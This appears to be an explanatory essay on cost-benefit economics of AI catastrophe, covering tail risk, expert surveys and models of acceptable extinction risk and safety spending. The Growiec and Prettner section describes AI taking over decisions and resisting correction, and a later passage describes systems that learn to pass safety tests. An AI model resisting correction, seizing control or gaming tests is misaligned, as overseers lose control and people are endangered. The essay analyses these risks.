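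This is close to the theorem's form because an unknown parameter makes the size of the loss open-ended. But the average length of the future grows slowly toward infinity as the lower limit on h falls. If h can't be lower than 1 in a million, the average is about 920 years. Lowering that limit to 1 in a billion raises the average only to about 1,600 years. In Weitzman's examples, a lower floor could make the price thousands of times higher.

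A growing population makes the stakes much larger. The lecture puts the number of people born so far at about 100 billion and cites an estimate that future people could outnumber them by a billion billion to one, which gives 10^29 lives. The number is finite because the sun and other resources won't last forever, but an analyst who uses it has the same practical problem as one who uses a tiny consumption floor. Her answer depends almost entirely on a bound that nobody can check. She can avoid this by discounting future lives, but by the lecture's calculation, a rate of 5% would make one life today worth more than 8 billion lives in 500 years.

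### Outcomes worse than death

Weitzman's floor is based on the assumption that nothing is worse than death, but Nordhaus's phrase "robotic enslavement" describes an outcome in which people may survive and wish they had died.

With η = 2 and λ = 100, Weitzman's utility above the floor is 101 − 1/C, which reaches 0 at about 1% of today's consumption. Everyone below that level counts as dead. If something kept them alive, utility would keep falling. At 0.1% of today's consumption, the loss would be about 10 times the loss from death, and at 0.01% it would be about 100 times. Nobody can live on so little, but consumption in these models stands for welfare in general, so pain or captivity can count as a fall in consumption even for someone with plenty to eat. If people could be kept alive in such conditions, the floor would no longer limit the loss, and Weitzman's answer was finite because of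 that limit.

The loss is bounded if there are limits on how bad a year of life can be, how many individuals suffer, and how long they suffer. For people now alive, lifespans limit the duration and the population limits the number. Neither limit holds if the suffering extends to new generations. Discounting would make later years count for less, but it wouldn't limit how many individuals suffer in each year.

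Studies of wages and risk can't supply the missing number, because they compare living with dying and don't measure how much worse than death a life can be. The possibility of lives worse than death is the hardest to rule out of the ways an AI catastrophe could have unlimited severity, but it also has the least evidence behind it. An analyst who thinks experience has a worst possible intensity can reasonably reject an infinite loss, but she would struggle to say how large the finite loss is.

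### What experts estimate

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts answered in three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasons. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. Even assuming practical countermeasures, they put the chance above 5% for every risk.

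The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Respondents answered questions about two levels of severity and about slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median and mean of the 1,321 answers to one version of the question.

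| Who answered | Outcome | By | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | An AI event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion | 2050 | 62% |
| Saeri and colleagues, panel mean | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, slow progress | An AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | 2050 | 1% |
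| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert, rapid progress | The same | 2050 | 5% |
| AI researchers in 2023, median | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| AI researchers in 2023, mean | The same | No date | 16.2% |

The last two rows come from the same respondents. If extinction is a fixed loss, the mean is the relevant figure, so an analyst who trusts every respondent equally should use 16.2% rather than the 5% that usually appears in headlines. She may not want to trust them equally, because the mean depends heavily on a minority who gave very high answers.

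Estimates also depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event began. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of selection and framing effects. In one survey, researchers' median date differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about automating all labour or building machines that could do most jobs as well as people.

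The panels' estimates are also hard to reconcile. The institute's experts placed about a quarter of their 62% probability before 2031, which implies about a 16% chance that any AI event will kill 50 people or cause $100 billion in losses by then. Saeri's panel gave a higher probability, 21.5%, to a single kind of risk, even though its threshold was $100 billion in losses or more than a million deaths. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, since Saeri's panel could also count harms that build up gradually or have no price, such as the collapse of democratic institutions.

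The finding about severity matters more for the theorem. Saeri and colleagues report that experts spread their probability over several levels of harm, which suggests that they were less sure how bad the harm would be than whether it would occur. The theorem requires this kind of uncertainty, but the survey can't show how fat the tail is. The top category starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses and has no upper end, so it groups a million deaths with 8 billion. Its two thresholds are also far apart. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $14.2 trillion, 142 times the financial threshold.

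The institute's two levels of severity give a rough idea of the slope. The higher threshold, ten per cent of humanity, is about 16 million times the lower one of 50 deaths, yet the probability by 2050 falls only from 62% to 5% if progress is rapid, and to 1% if it is slow. If the tail follows a power law, these figures imply exponents of about 0.15 and 0.25, so each tenfold increase in deaths would reduce the probability by only 30% to 44%. The calculation is crude, because financial losses alone can also meet the lower threshold and the 62% doesn't assume either pace of progress. Still, a tail like this would have an infinite average if the number of victims were unlimited.

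An AI catastrophe cannot kill more people than are alive, so the shape of the tail beyond the upper threshold of 10% of humanity matters much less than one might expect. If there is a 5% chance that more than 10% of humanity dies, such catastrophes contribute between 40 million and 400 million expected deaths, however the probability is distributed above the threshold. Disagreement about the 5% matters at least as much. Some forecasters thought that smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe could reach that size, which would make the tail thinner near the top.

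### What risk models and incident records show

Some researchers estimate a distribution of losses from its parts instead of asking experts for it directly. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. They multiplied the number of attackers, the yearly attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success, drawing each factor at random from a range that reflected expert opinion.

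Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for one model, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller companies. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest that this may be simply because a probability can't exceed 1. The mean of the combined distribution of yearly losses lay above the middle half of the outcomes, which they take as a sign of a heavier tail.

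A mean above the upper quartile is a sign of skew, but it doesn't show that the tail is fat in the sense the theorem needs. A lognormal loss has such a mean whenever the standard deviation of its logarithm exceeds about 1.35, yet its logarithm has a thin tail. Multiplying several uncertain factors tends to produce a roughly lognormal distribution.

The width of the ranges still affected the results. The researchers also used language models as simulated experts, and in some scenarios the models' ranges were much narrower and more symmetric than the skewed ranges in the baseline without AI. The calculated risk was then sometimes lower with AI than without it, partly because the narrower ranges lacked the high values that raised the baseline average.

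Other frameworks exclude open-ended severity by assumption. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lets AI change the number of attacks and their chance of success but, in its main version, holds the harm from each successful attack fixed. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm, which makes sense only if that expectation is finite. These assumptions are reasonable for ordinary regulation, but they don't provide evidence about the tail.

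*RiskNet* (2026) groups about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and finds that the number of reports per incident follows a power law. That number measures publicity, and a harmless but embarrassing failure can attract more coverage than a fatal one. The power law therefore does not establish that uncertainty about AI catastrophe has a fat tail.

Records of harm itself are too coarse to show how fat the tail is. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses, had 1,498 incidents in June 2026 and rates their severity only by rank. Ranks can't give a tail exponent because they don't show how much worse a 4 is than a 3. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) analyses the severity of self-driving vehicle incidents and rates 96% as negligible or minor and only three as "substantial". *A Closer Look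 at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) adds that such databases suffer from reporting bias.

The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence that one is unlikely. If none of 1,498 independent incidents killed a million people, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above about 1 in 500 per incident. This bound also assumes future incidents will come from the same distribution as past ones.

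*Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives reasons to doubt that they will. According to an analysis by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. The largest losses seem to have grown over a similar period, from an airline chatbot's invented refund policy to false search results that, a solar company claims in a lawsuit, cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. The report warns that losses "could become heavy-tailed". The company has a commercial interest in the subject, and a few lawsuits don't establish a trend. But if the worst incidents are getting larger, the expected loss could be growing even while the incident rate falls.

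### The tail of possible benefits

AI could also make people much better off than anyone expects, and an unlimited gain might seem to balance an unlimited loss. Growth forecasts have a long upper tail. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in each of five groups expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with about 1.7% in official and private long-run forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects that if progress is rapid, advanced economies will grow by 5% in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%.

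How much this matters depends on η. With η = 2, utility is −1/C and cannot rise above 0. Twenty-five years of growth at 2% would raise utility from −1 to −0.61, and at 10% to −0.09. Infinite wealth would add only another 0.09. With λ = 100, death lowers utility by 100 units, so no upper tail in consumption can compensate for even a 1% chance of it.

With η below 1, the asymmetry reverses. If the logarithm of consumption follows a Student-t distribution, with fat tails on both sides, expected utility is minus infinity for η above 1 and plus infinity for η below 1. An economist who assumes η = 0.5 could therefore "prove" that society should accept almost any risk for the sake of AI, with the same kind of argument that Weitzman uses for caution. (Expected *marginal* utility has no such mirror image. It is infinite in both cases, because an extra unit is worth almost nothing to the very rich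 and an enormous amount to the destitute.)

The limit that η puts on the value of wealth does not apply to longer lives or additional people. The institute's median expert expects US life expectancy to reach 95 years by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. That ten-year difference is a finite benefit, but the value of a future with vastly more people, each living far longer, is open-ended in the same way as the value of the future that extinction would destroy.

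If an analyst allows both unlimited gains of this kind and unlimited suffering, each with a tail fat enough to have an infinite average, the expected value of developing AI is undefined rather than infinite, as in the Pasadena game.

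## What do cost-benefit studies of AI catastrophe find, and why are their answers finite?

Economists who do cost-benefit analyses of AI catastrophe get finite answers because they usually limit how much the worst and best outcomes can count. They treat extinction as the loss of a fixed number of lives, each with a finite value, and most choose a utility function under which extra wealth soon adds little. Their conclusions range from spending nothing on safety to never building the most advanced systems.

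### How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

Jones (2023), a Stanford economist, asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* when people should accept some risk of extinction in return for rapid economic growth. In the paper's first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones made up the risk figure for illustration. The model sets the utility of death at 0 and adds a constant to the usual utility function so that life is better than death. Jones chose the constant so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, or about $250,000 for an average American who consumes $40,000.

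Call that ratio v. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption but costs 1% × v in expected lives, measured in the same units. People should therefore continue until

v = 10% / 1% = 10.

The ratio v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. At η = 1, v is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption (with today's consumption set at 1), so consumption must grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years, during which the accumulated risk of extinction reaches one in three. At η = 2, v is 7C − 1, where C is consumption. It reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and the accumulated risk is 4%.

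If the yearly risk is 2%, people should stop when v reaches 5. It is already 6, so they should not use the AI at all, whether η is 1, 2 or 3. This assumes average American consumption. With η = 2, a person who consumes half as much has a v of 2.5. By the same formula, she would want to use the AI for about five years, accepting a 10% risk of extinction.

In a second model, society takes the whole risk at once. If it survives, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. Jones also considers a case where AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

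| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With η = 2, even infinite consumption justifies at most a 7.1% risk. Utility is 7 − 1/C, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Someone who would otherwise stay at 6 forever should accept a risk of up to one in seven to reach 7. But ordinary growth would deliver half that gain anyway, once future years are discounted, which halves the acceptable risk.

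This limit does not apply to longer lives. A lower death rate and a lower chance of extinction both reduce a person's chance of dying, so Jones says they are in the same units.

Discounting is the other assumption that keeps these answers finite. When Jones lowers the discount rate so far that it almost cancels the lower death rate, the value of a future with AI approaches infinity. Society should then accept a risk of more than 90% in exchange for infinite consumption and longer lives, even with η at 3. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the same change in discounting lowers the acceptable risk at η = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%. A lower discount rate can therefore raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives.

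### How much should society spend on safety?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumed that people will develop AI and asked how much they should pay to make it safer. The argument starts from the official value of a life, about $10 million. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000.

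Jones compares this with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by limiting their own activity, when they faced a death rate of about 0.3%. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. Jones concedes that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount, so the comparison shows only that a society is willing to make such a sacrifice.

In the model, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones sets η to 2 and gives no weight to future generations. He values a life at 180 years' consumption, but this value falls to about 120 after discounting and adjusting for people being ten years older when the danger arrives.

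The best policy in this baseline is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If society also values one future generation as large as the present one, the best budget rises to 29.5%. Jones then drew the inputs at random 10 million times, with the initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP across these draws. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of them, but zero in a third, mostly because the risk was small and hard to reduce.

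The baseline figure is too high for these inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP and reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point. By the $100,000 calculation, that reduction is worth about 0.4 years' GDP, so the spending would cost roughly four times its benefit. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The equation counts ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost.

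The next table shows the results if the equation includes the cost of all ten years and nothing else changes. Jones reports the first three figures in the middle column, and the others come from solving the equation.

| Risk without spending | Best yearly share of GDP, original equation | Best yearly share of GDP, all ten years charged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
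| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

With the correction, spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%. The simulations use the same equation, so their average is also too high. But the baseline also uses a very pessimistic assumption about how much risk spending can remove, so the correction doesn't refute the case for spending. If spending a year's GDP removed 90% of the removable risk instead of half, the corrected equation would justify spending about 1.4% of GDP a year even at an initial risk of 1%.

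The answer is finite because the most anyone can lose is their life, which is valued at $10 million. Giving future people more weight would move the best budget closer to 100% of GDP, but never all the way, because with η = 2 people's last bit of consumption is infinitely valuable.

### Lashkari's objections

At a conference, the Federal Reserve economist Danial Lashkari praised the spending paper's boldness but questioned most of its inputs. In the slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2023; the year must be a slip, since Jones wrote the paper in 2025), Lashkari doubts the parallel with Covid-19. People could see who was dying of Covid and what the response cost, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. Lashkari also thinks surveys of AI researchers may suffer from framing effects and overconfidence.

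Another objection is that Jones treats safety spending and AI development as separate choices. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast companies develop AI, so part of their cost would be lost growth, which is the subject of Jones's first paper but not the second.

Lashkari's most damaging point concerns η. If people get 1% richer, the value they place on their lives rises by about

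η + 1/v percent.

Studies of actual choices put this figure between 0.5 and 1, which implies an η between about 0.3 and 0.8 if v = 6. Similar evidence counted against Weitzman's consumption floor, which needs an η above 1. Jones also needs an η above 1, because otherwise utility has no upper limit and people should accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption.

The problem arises even without infinite consumption. In Jones's first model with η = 0.5 and a 2% yearly risk, 10% growth eventually raises utility by about 5% a year, while the chance of survival falls by 2% a year. Expected utility therefore grows without limit the longer society uses the AI, even though extinction becomes practically certain. After 100 years the chance of survival is 14%, yet expected utility is almost seven times today's level.

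Most economists would take this as a reason to reject η = 0.5 for choices of this size, and Jones finds the willingness to gamble everything on infinite consumption unappealing. But if we reject it for that reason, the conclusion that growth isn't worth much extinction risk depends partly on a judgement about which answers are acceptable. The evidence on how people value their lives supports the opposite conclusion.

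### Does Jones's result point the same way as the dismal theorem?

The Australian Treasury's lecture on extinction, which the politician and economist Andrew Leigh gave in May 2026, also discusses Jones's spending result. Leigh said that it doesn't rely on the dismal theorem but "points in the same direction". (He also gave the figure of 8% of GDP as Jones's baseline, though it is the average from the simulations.)

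The first half of the claim is right, because Jones's model has a single possible catastrophe with a fixed loss, and so no fat tail. The second half is true only in the loose sense that both arguments can justify large sacrifices to prevent a disaster.

Uncertainty itself raises the price people should pay in Weitzman's model, but uncertainty about the risk doesn't change the best budget in Jones's model, because only the average risk matters when the loss is fixed.

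The simulations can hide this because they don't model an uncertain planner. For each draw, Jones calculates the best budget for someone who knows all the inputs exactly, and he then averages those budgets. If the risk, the removable share and the value of life are independent, a planner who had to choose one budget before learning them would multiply their averages and get the baseline answer again.

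In Jones's model, the best choice can be to spend nothing, and a better estimate of the average risk would improve the answer. But under the dismal theorem, a better estimate of the average wouldn't help if nobody knew how bad the worst outcomes could be.

### When would people rather not build it?

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, studied transformative AI, which they define as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. They think the fastest growth requires such a system to take over major decisions, because human decision makers would slow growth down. Extinction can follow if the system has the wrong goals from the start, or if it starts with good goals but is not corrigible, meaning that it resists correction when circumstances change.

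Let p₁ be the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ the chance that an initially well-meaning system is not corrigible. The probability of doom is

p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄].

If takeover is certain and p₃ and p₄ are both 30%, this is 51%. Growiec and Prettner describe several ways it could happen. A system might maximise a measure of human consumption that leaves out something vital, such as fresh water, or it might stop working after people have come to depend on it.

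They compare a future without takeover, in which consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with one in which it grows by 5% to 40% a year. At 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%, a representative person with η = 1 would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction. With η = 2, she would accept a chance of only about 1 in 87,000, so she would want nobody to develop transformative AI unless it were almost perfectly safe. If extinction were certain but delayed, she would want at least 42 years of rapid growth first with η = 1, and at least 379 years with η = 2.

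The figure of 1 in 87,000 depends on how Growiec and Prettner scale utility. They give death a utility of 0 and measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to stay alive. This minimum works much like Weitzman's floor. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum, as if someone could survive on about a dollar a year. With η = 2, utility is then already within 0.002% of its upper limit, so growth can barely raise it further. A year of life is worth about 47,000 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's model.

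The next table recalculates the acceptable risk for higher minimums, keeping η at 2, growth at 30% and the discount rate at 3%.

| Minimum consumption, as a share of today's | Value of a year of life, in years' consumption | Acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 47,000 | 47,000 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 50 | 49 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 7 | 6 | 7.8% |

With Jones's value of life, the acceptable risk is close to 8%. Many AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe below that and many put it above, so the model no longer settles whether to build transformative AI.

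Two of the paper's other results for η = 2 are doubtful under its own assumptions. Growiec and Prettner report that a 30% risk of immediate extinction, followed by a 30% risk later, is acceptable if the later extinction comes at least 1,785 years after takeover. But a 30% immediate risk is far above the level they find acceptable, so no delay in the second risk could make the combination acceptable. They also conclude that people should never accept a risk that builds up gradually as consumption grows. They found no acceptable level with their method, but there must be one, since AI with a small enough risk would leave people better off than no AI.

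They also ask what people would pay to make the technology safe. With η = 1, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption in every future year. Because consumption in that future grows by 30% a year, people who gave up this much would be back at today's level in about seven years.

The answer is finite because the discount rate limits the value of even permanent explosive growth. The model also keeps every survivor at or above the minimum, which rules out lives worse than death.

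### The case from present people's interests

Shulman and Thornley multiply the number of American lives a policy would save by the official value of a life, without using a utility function. The result is finite because it can't exceed the total value of all American lives.

They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of risk over the next hundred years, which are 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about a 1.85% chance per decade of a global catastrophe, and about a 1% chance per decade that a given American dies in one. Their proposed package costs less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes better protective equipment and vaccines, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance.

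They assume the package lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. They prefer to assume a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, which makes the benefit more than 20 times the cost.

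AI accounts for a small part of the package, at most about $10 billion. If reducing the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, that part would pay for itself by lowering the chance by 1 in 65,000. This is about 1/700 of the AI risk over the decade on Ord's figures. No one has measured what safety research achieves, but the threshold is low enough that a rough judgement may be enough to decide whether the spending is worthwhile.

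Shulman and Thornley object, partly on practical grounds, to basing government policy on the value of all future generations. Such a policy might require governments to build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, or to pay scientists to avoid slightly risky work. Governments might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for it.

They also think this policy would add little safety, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies the most effective measures, and each measure leaves less risk for the next one to reduce. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape causes extinction, so the total risk of extinction is 1%. Halving one of these chances lowers the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, and then halving the other lowers it by only another 0.25 points.

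Citizens who care about future generations can still pay to protect them. If each American were willing to contribute $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors might rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley would count this money as part of what present people are willing to pay, so the analysis needs no separate theory of what future lives are worth.

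### What does delay cost?

Slowing AI down could give researchers time to make it safer, but people who might have benefited from it would die in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs this tradeoff for people already alive. He argues that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will eventually die without it. On this view, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), recommends moving quickly to the capability in many cases, then pausing briefly before full deployment.

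A simple calculation shows how such large risks can look acceptable. Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If she cares only about her expected number of years, she should accept a risk of up to 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If each extra year is worth less than the one before, so that the value of a life grows with the square root of its length, the limit is 83%. Both limits approach 100% as the life expected with superintelligence gets longer, because neither calculation caps the value of a long life.

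In the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic objected that such calculations assume away most moral and practical problems, and that people would quote them to support going faster. The reply was that this standpoint may not be the right one overall but could still be part of a more plausible view.

Jones's figures allow a rough estimate of the harm from delaying AI. If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, each year of delay exposes everyone to an extra 0.5% chance of dying. Ignoring lost growth, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.5 percentage points. For a month's delay, the threshold is about 0.04 points.

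*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) estimates how much a pause might reduce the danger in one scenario of rapid AI progress. It measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, which adds up the risk over time and gives a chance of survival of e^(−H). In the main case, a one-month pause at the start lowers H by 0.117, which would raise a 50% chance of survival to about 56%. If companies move their research computing into safety work during the pause, they learn about twice as fast and the month lowers H by 0.255.

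The safety benefit of a pause shrinks over time and becomes negative after about 16 months, when pausing would be a bad idea even if the delay did no other harm. By then the existing systems are already dangerous, so people stay exposed to them during the pause, and new knowledge can prevent less future danger. These figures come from one scenario and don't subtract what people lose by getting AI's benefits later. Still, the first month's gain is so far above 0.04 points that deaths from waiting would hardly matter to the decision.

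### Which inputs matter most?

The table shows how much each result changes when one input changes. The rows on spending use Jones's original equation. The two spending rows on η and the row on the yearly value of life are separate calculations.

| Question | Input that changes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk worth accepting for 10% growth | η, from 1.01 to 3 | 35% to 1.9% |
| The same, with η = 2 | Yearly death rate with AI, from 1% to 0.5% | 4.9% to 29% |
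| Extinction risk worth accepting for 30% growth | η, from 1 to 2 | 45% to 0.001% |
| The same, with η = 2 | Value of a year of life, from 6 to 47,000 years' consumption | 7.8% to 0.001% |
| Share of GDP to spend on safety | Risk without spending, from 0.5% to 2% | 8.3% to 23.2% |
| The same | Share of the risk that spending can remove, from 20% to 80% | 5.9% to 20.8% |
| The same | Value of a life, from $5 million to $15 million | 8.3% to 20.2% |
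| The same | η, from 1 to 2 | 18% to 15.8% |
| The same | η, from 2 to 3 | 15.8% to 14% |
| Benefit of the $400 billion package | Reduction in risk, from 0.1 to 0.5 points | $646 billion to $3.2 trillion |
| The same | Value of a life, from $7 million to $11.8 million | $646 billion to $1.1 trillion |

Whether to build the technology depends mostly on η and on how much longer people would live. But η hardly affects how much to spend on safety, because Jones takes the value of a life directly from official figures and the sacrifices are moderate.

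Jones's spending equation multiplies the initial risk, the share of that risk that can be removed, and the value of a life, so doubling any one of them has the same effect. The one people know least about therefore adds the most uncertainty to the result. Estimates of the value of a life differ by a factor of about five, and experts' estimates of the risk differ by more.

The effect of spending may be the most uncertain input. In Jones's baseline, spending $400 billion, about 1.4% of a year's US GDP, would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume that the same sum, spread over three dangers instead of one, would lower risk by at least 0.1 points, or 20 times as much. Both figures are judgements, and the difference between them is large enough to decide whether the spending is worthwhile.

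## How can an AI safety measure be judged when the answer depends on the tail?

An analyst may be able to tell whether an AI safety measure is worth its cost without being able to estimate its value. Suppose a government is deciding whether to introduce independent safety tests for every powerful new AI system. The programme would cost 1% of one year's consumption, paid before any disaster, and there is a 1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.

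### Does the recommendation settle?

An analyst can test the AI programme the way Nordhaus tests the ban on building near an earthquake fault. She lowers the probability cut-off step by step to include rarer outcomes, and checks whether the recommendation keeps changing.

Suppose the 1% danger consists of ever rarer and worse outcomes. There is a 0.9% chance of a catastrophe that leaves people with a tenth of today's consumption, a 0.09% chance of one that leaves a hundredth, and so on. With η = 2, each step makes the loss of utility about ten times larger and its probability ten times smaller. Every step therefore adds about 0.09 units to the expected loss, and the total grows without limit.

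Giving up 1% of consumption lowers utility by about 0.010 units, so the programme passes if its expected gain is larger than that. The table shows the gain under three assumptions about what the tests achieve.

| Chance of the rarest outcome included | Every outcome becomes 20% less likely | Every outcome becomes 5% less likely | The first two become 20% less likely, all worse ones 20% more likely |
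|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| 0.09% | 0.034 | 0.009 | 0.034 |
| 0.009% | 0.052 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 0.0009% | 0.070 | 0.018 | −0.002 |

If the tests make every outcome 20% less likely, the programme passes at the first cut-off and at all later ones. The analyst can then recommend it without knowing anything about the tail, even though its calculated value never stops growing as she includes worse outcomes. Deciding how much to spend is harder than deciding whether to approve one programme, because the best budget might keep rising too.

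If the tests make every outcome only 5% less likely, the programme fails at the first two cut-offs and passes from the third onwards. But the third outcome leaves people with a thousandth of today's consumption, which is below the floor Weitzman would set if the catastrophe value λ is 100. With that floor, the total gain is only 0.009 units and the programme fails. It passes if λ is above about 320. Estimates of λ from value-of-life studies run from about 75 to 400, a range too wide to determine whether the programme passes.

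The last column, which is the most worrying, could describe tests that catch ordinary failures but give developers false confidence in systems that have merely learned to pass. The programme looks good at the first three cut-offs, harmful at the fourth, and worse beyond that. An analyst who stopped before the fourth would recommend it. She may never know the probabilities in the far tail, but she should at least ask whether the measure would make the worst outcomes more or less likely.

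### How effective does the measure have to be?

Another approach is to leave the measure's effect unknown and calculate how large it would have to be. This is called break-even analysis. Weitzman didn't do this calculation for AI, but it follows from his utility function with η = 2 if the catastrophe kills everyone. Giving up a share w of consumption costs 1/(1 − w) − 1 units of utility, and lowering the chance of catastrophe by Δ gains Δ × λ. The measure breaks even when

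Δ = [1/(1 − w) − 1] / λ.

The table gives this reduction in percentage points. The last column shows the case where the government has to pay for forty years to reduce the same danger.

| Catastrophe value λ | Cost of 1% of one year's consumption | Cost of 10% of one year's consumption | Cost of 1% a year for 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.040 |

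The total risk is only one percentage point, so a measure that must reduce it by more than that to justify its cost can't be worthwhile, even if it eliminates the risk entirely.

At λ = 100, the testing programme has to prevent one in every hundred catastrophes that would otherwise happen. People who know the tests can more easily judge whether that is plausible than estimate the exact effect.

If λ is between 75 and 400, its exact value affects the decision only when the tests would lower the danger by between 0.0025 and 0.013 points. A reduction of 0.005 points, for instance, justifies the programme if λ is above 200. A reduction of 0.1 points justifies it at any λ above about 10, so the programme is worthwhile across the whole range of estimates. A reduction of only 0.001 points isn't enough at any of them, because λ would have to be above about 1,000.

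The initial danger determines what share of it a programme must remove to break even. At λ = 100, the break-even reduction is 0.01 percentage points whether the initial danger is 0.1% or 10%, which is a tenth of the smaller danger and a thousandth of the larger one. People who disagree about where the danger lies in this range may therefore agree that the programme is worthwhile if they think it would remove more than a tenth of the danger.

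As λ grows without limit, the break-even reduction shrinks to zero and the cost of the programme stops mattering. A measure is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe and unacceptable if it raises it. Someone who thinks the loss is unlimited still has to work out whether the measure lowers or raises that chance.

### What official guidance asks for

Circular A-4, the US Office of Management and Budget's 2003 guidance on analysing federal regulations, requires a formal probability analysis for rules with an impact of more than a billion dollars. One per cent of American consumption is roughly $200 billion, so the testing programme would easily qualify. Agencies would have to provide a probability distribution for the danger, although that distribution is the main thing in dispute. The circular also recommends break-even analysis when agencies can't put a value on an important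 benefit, and that method suits this case better.

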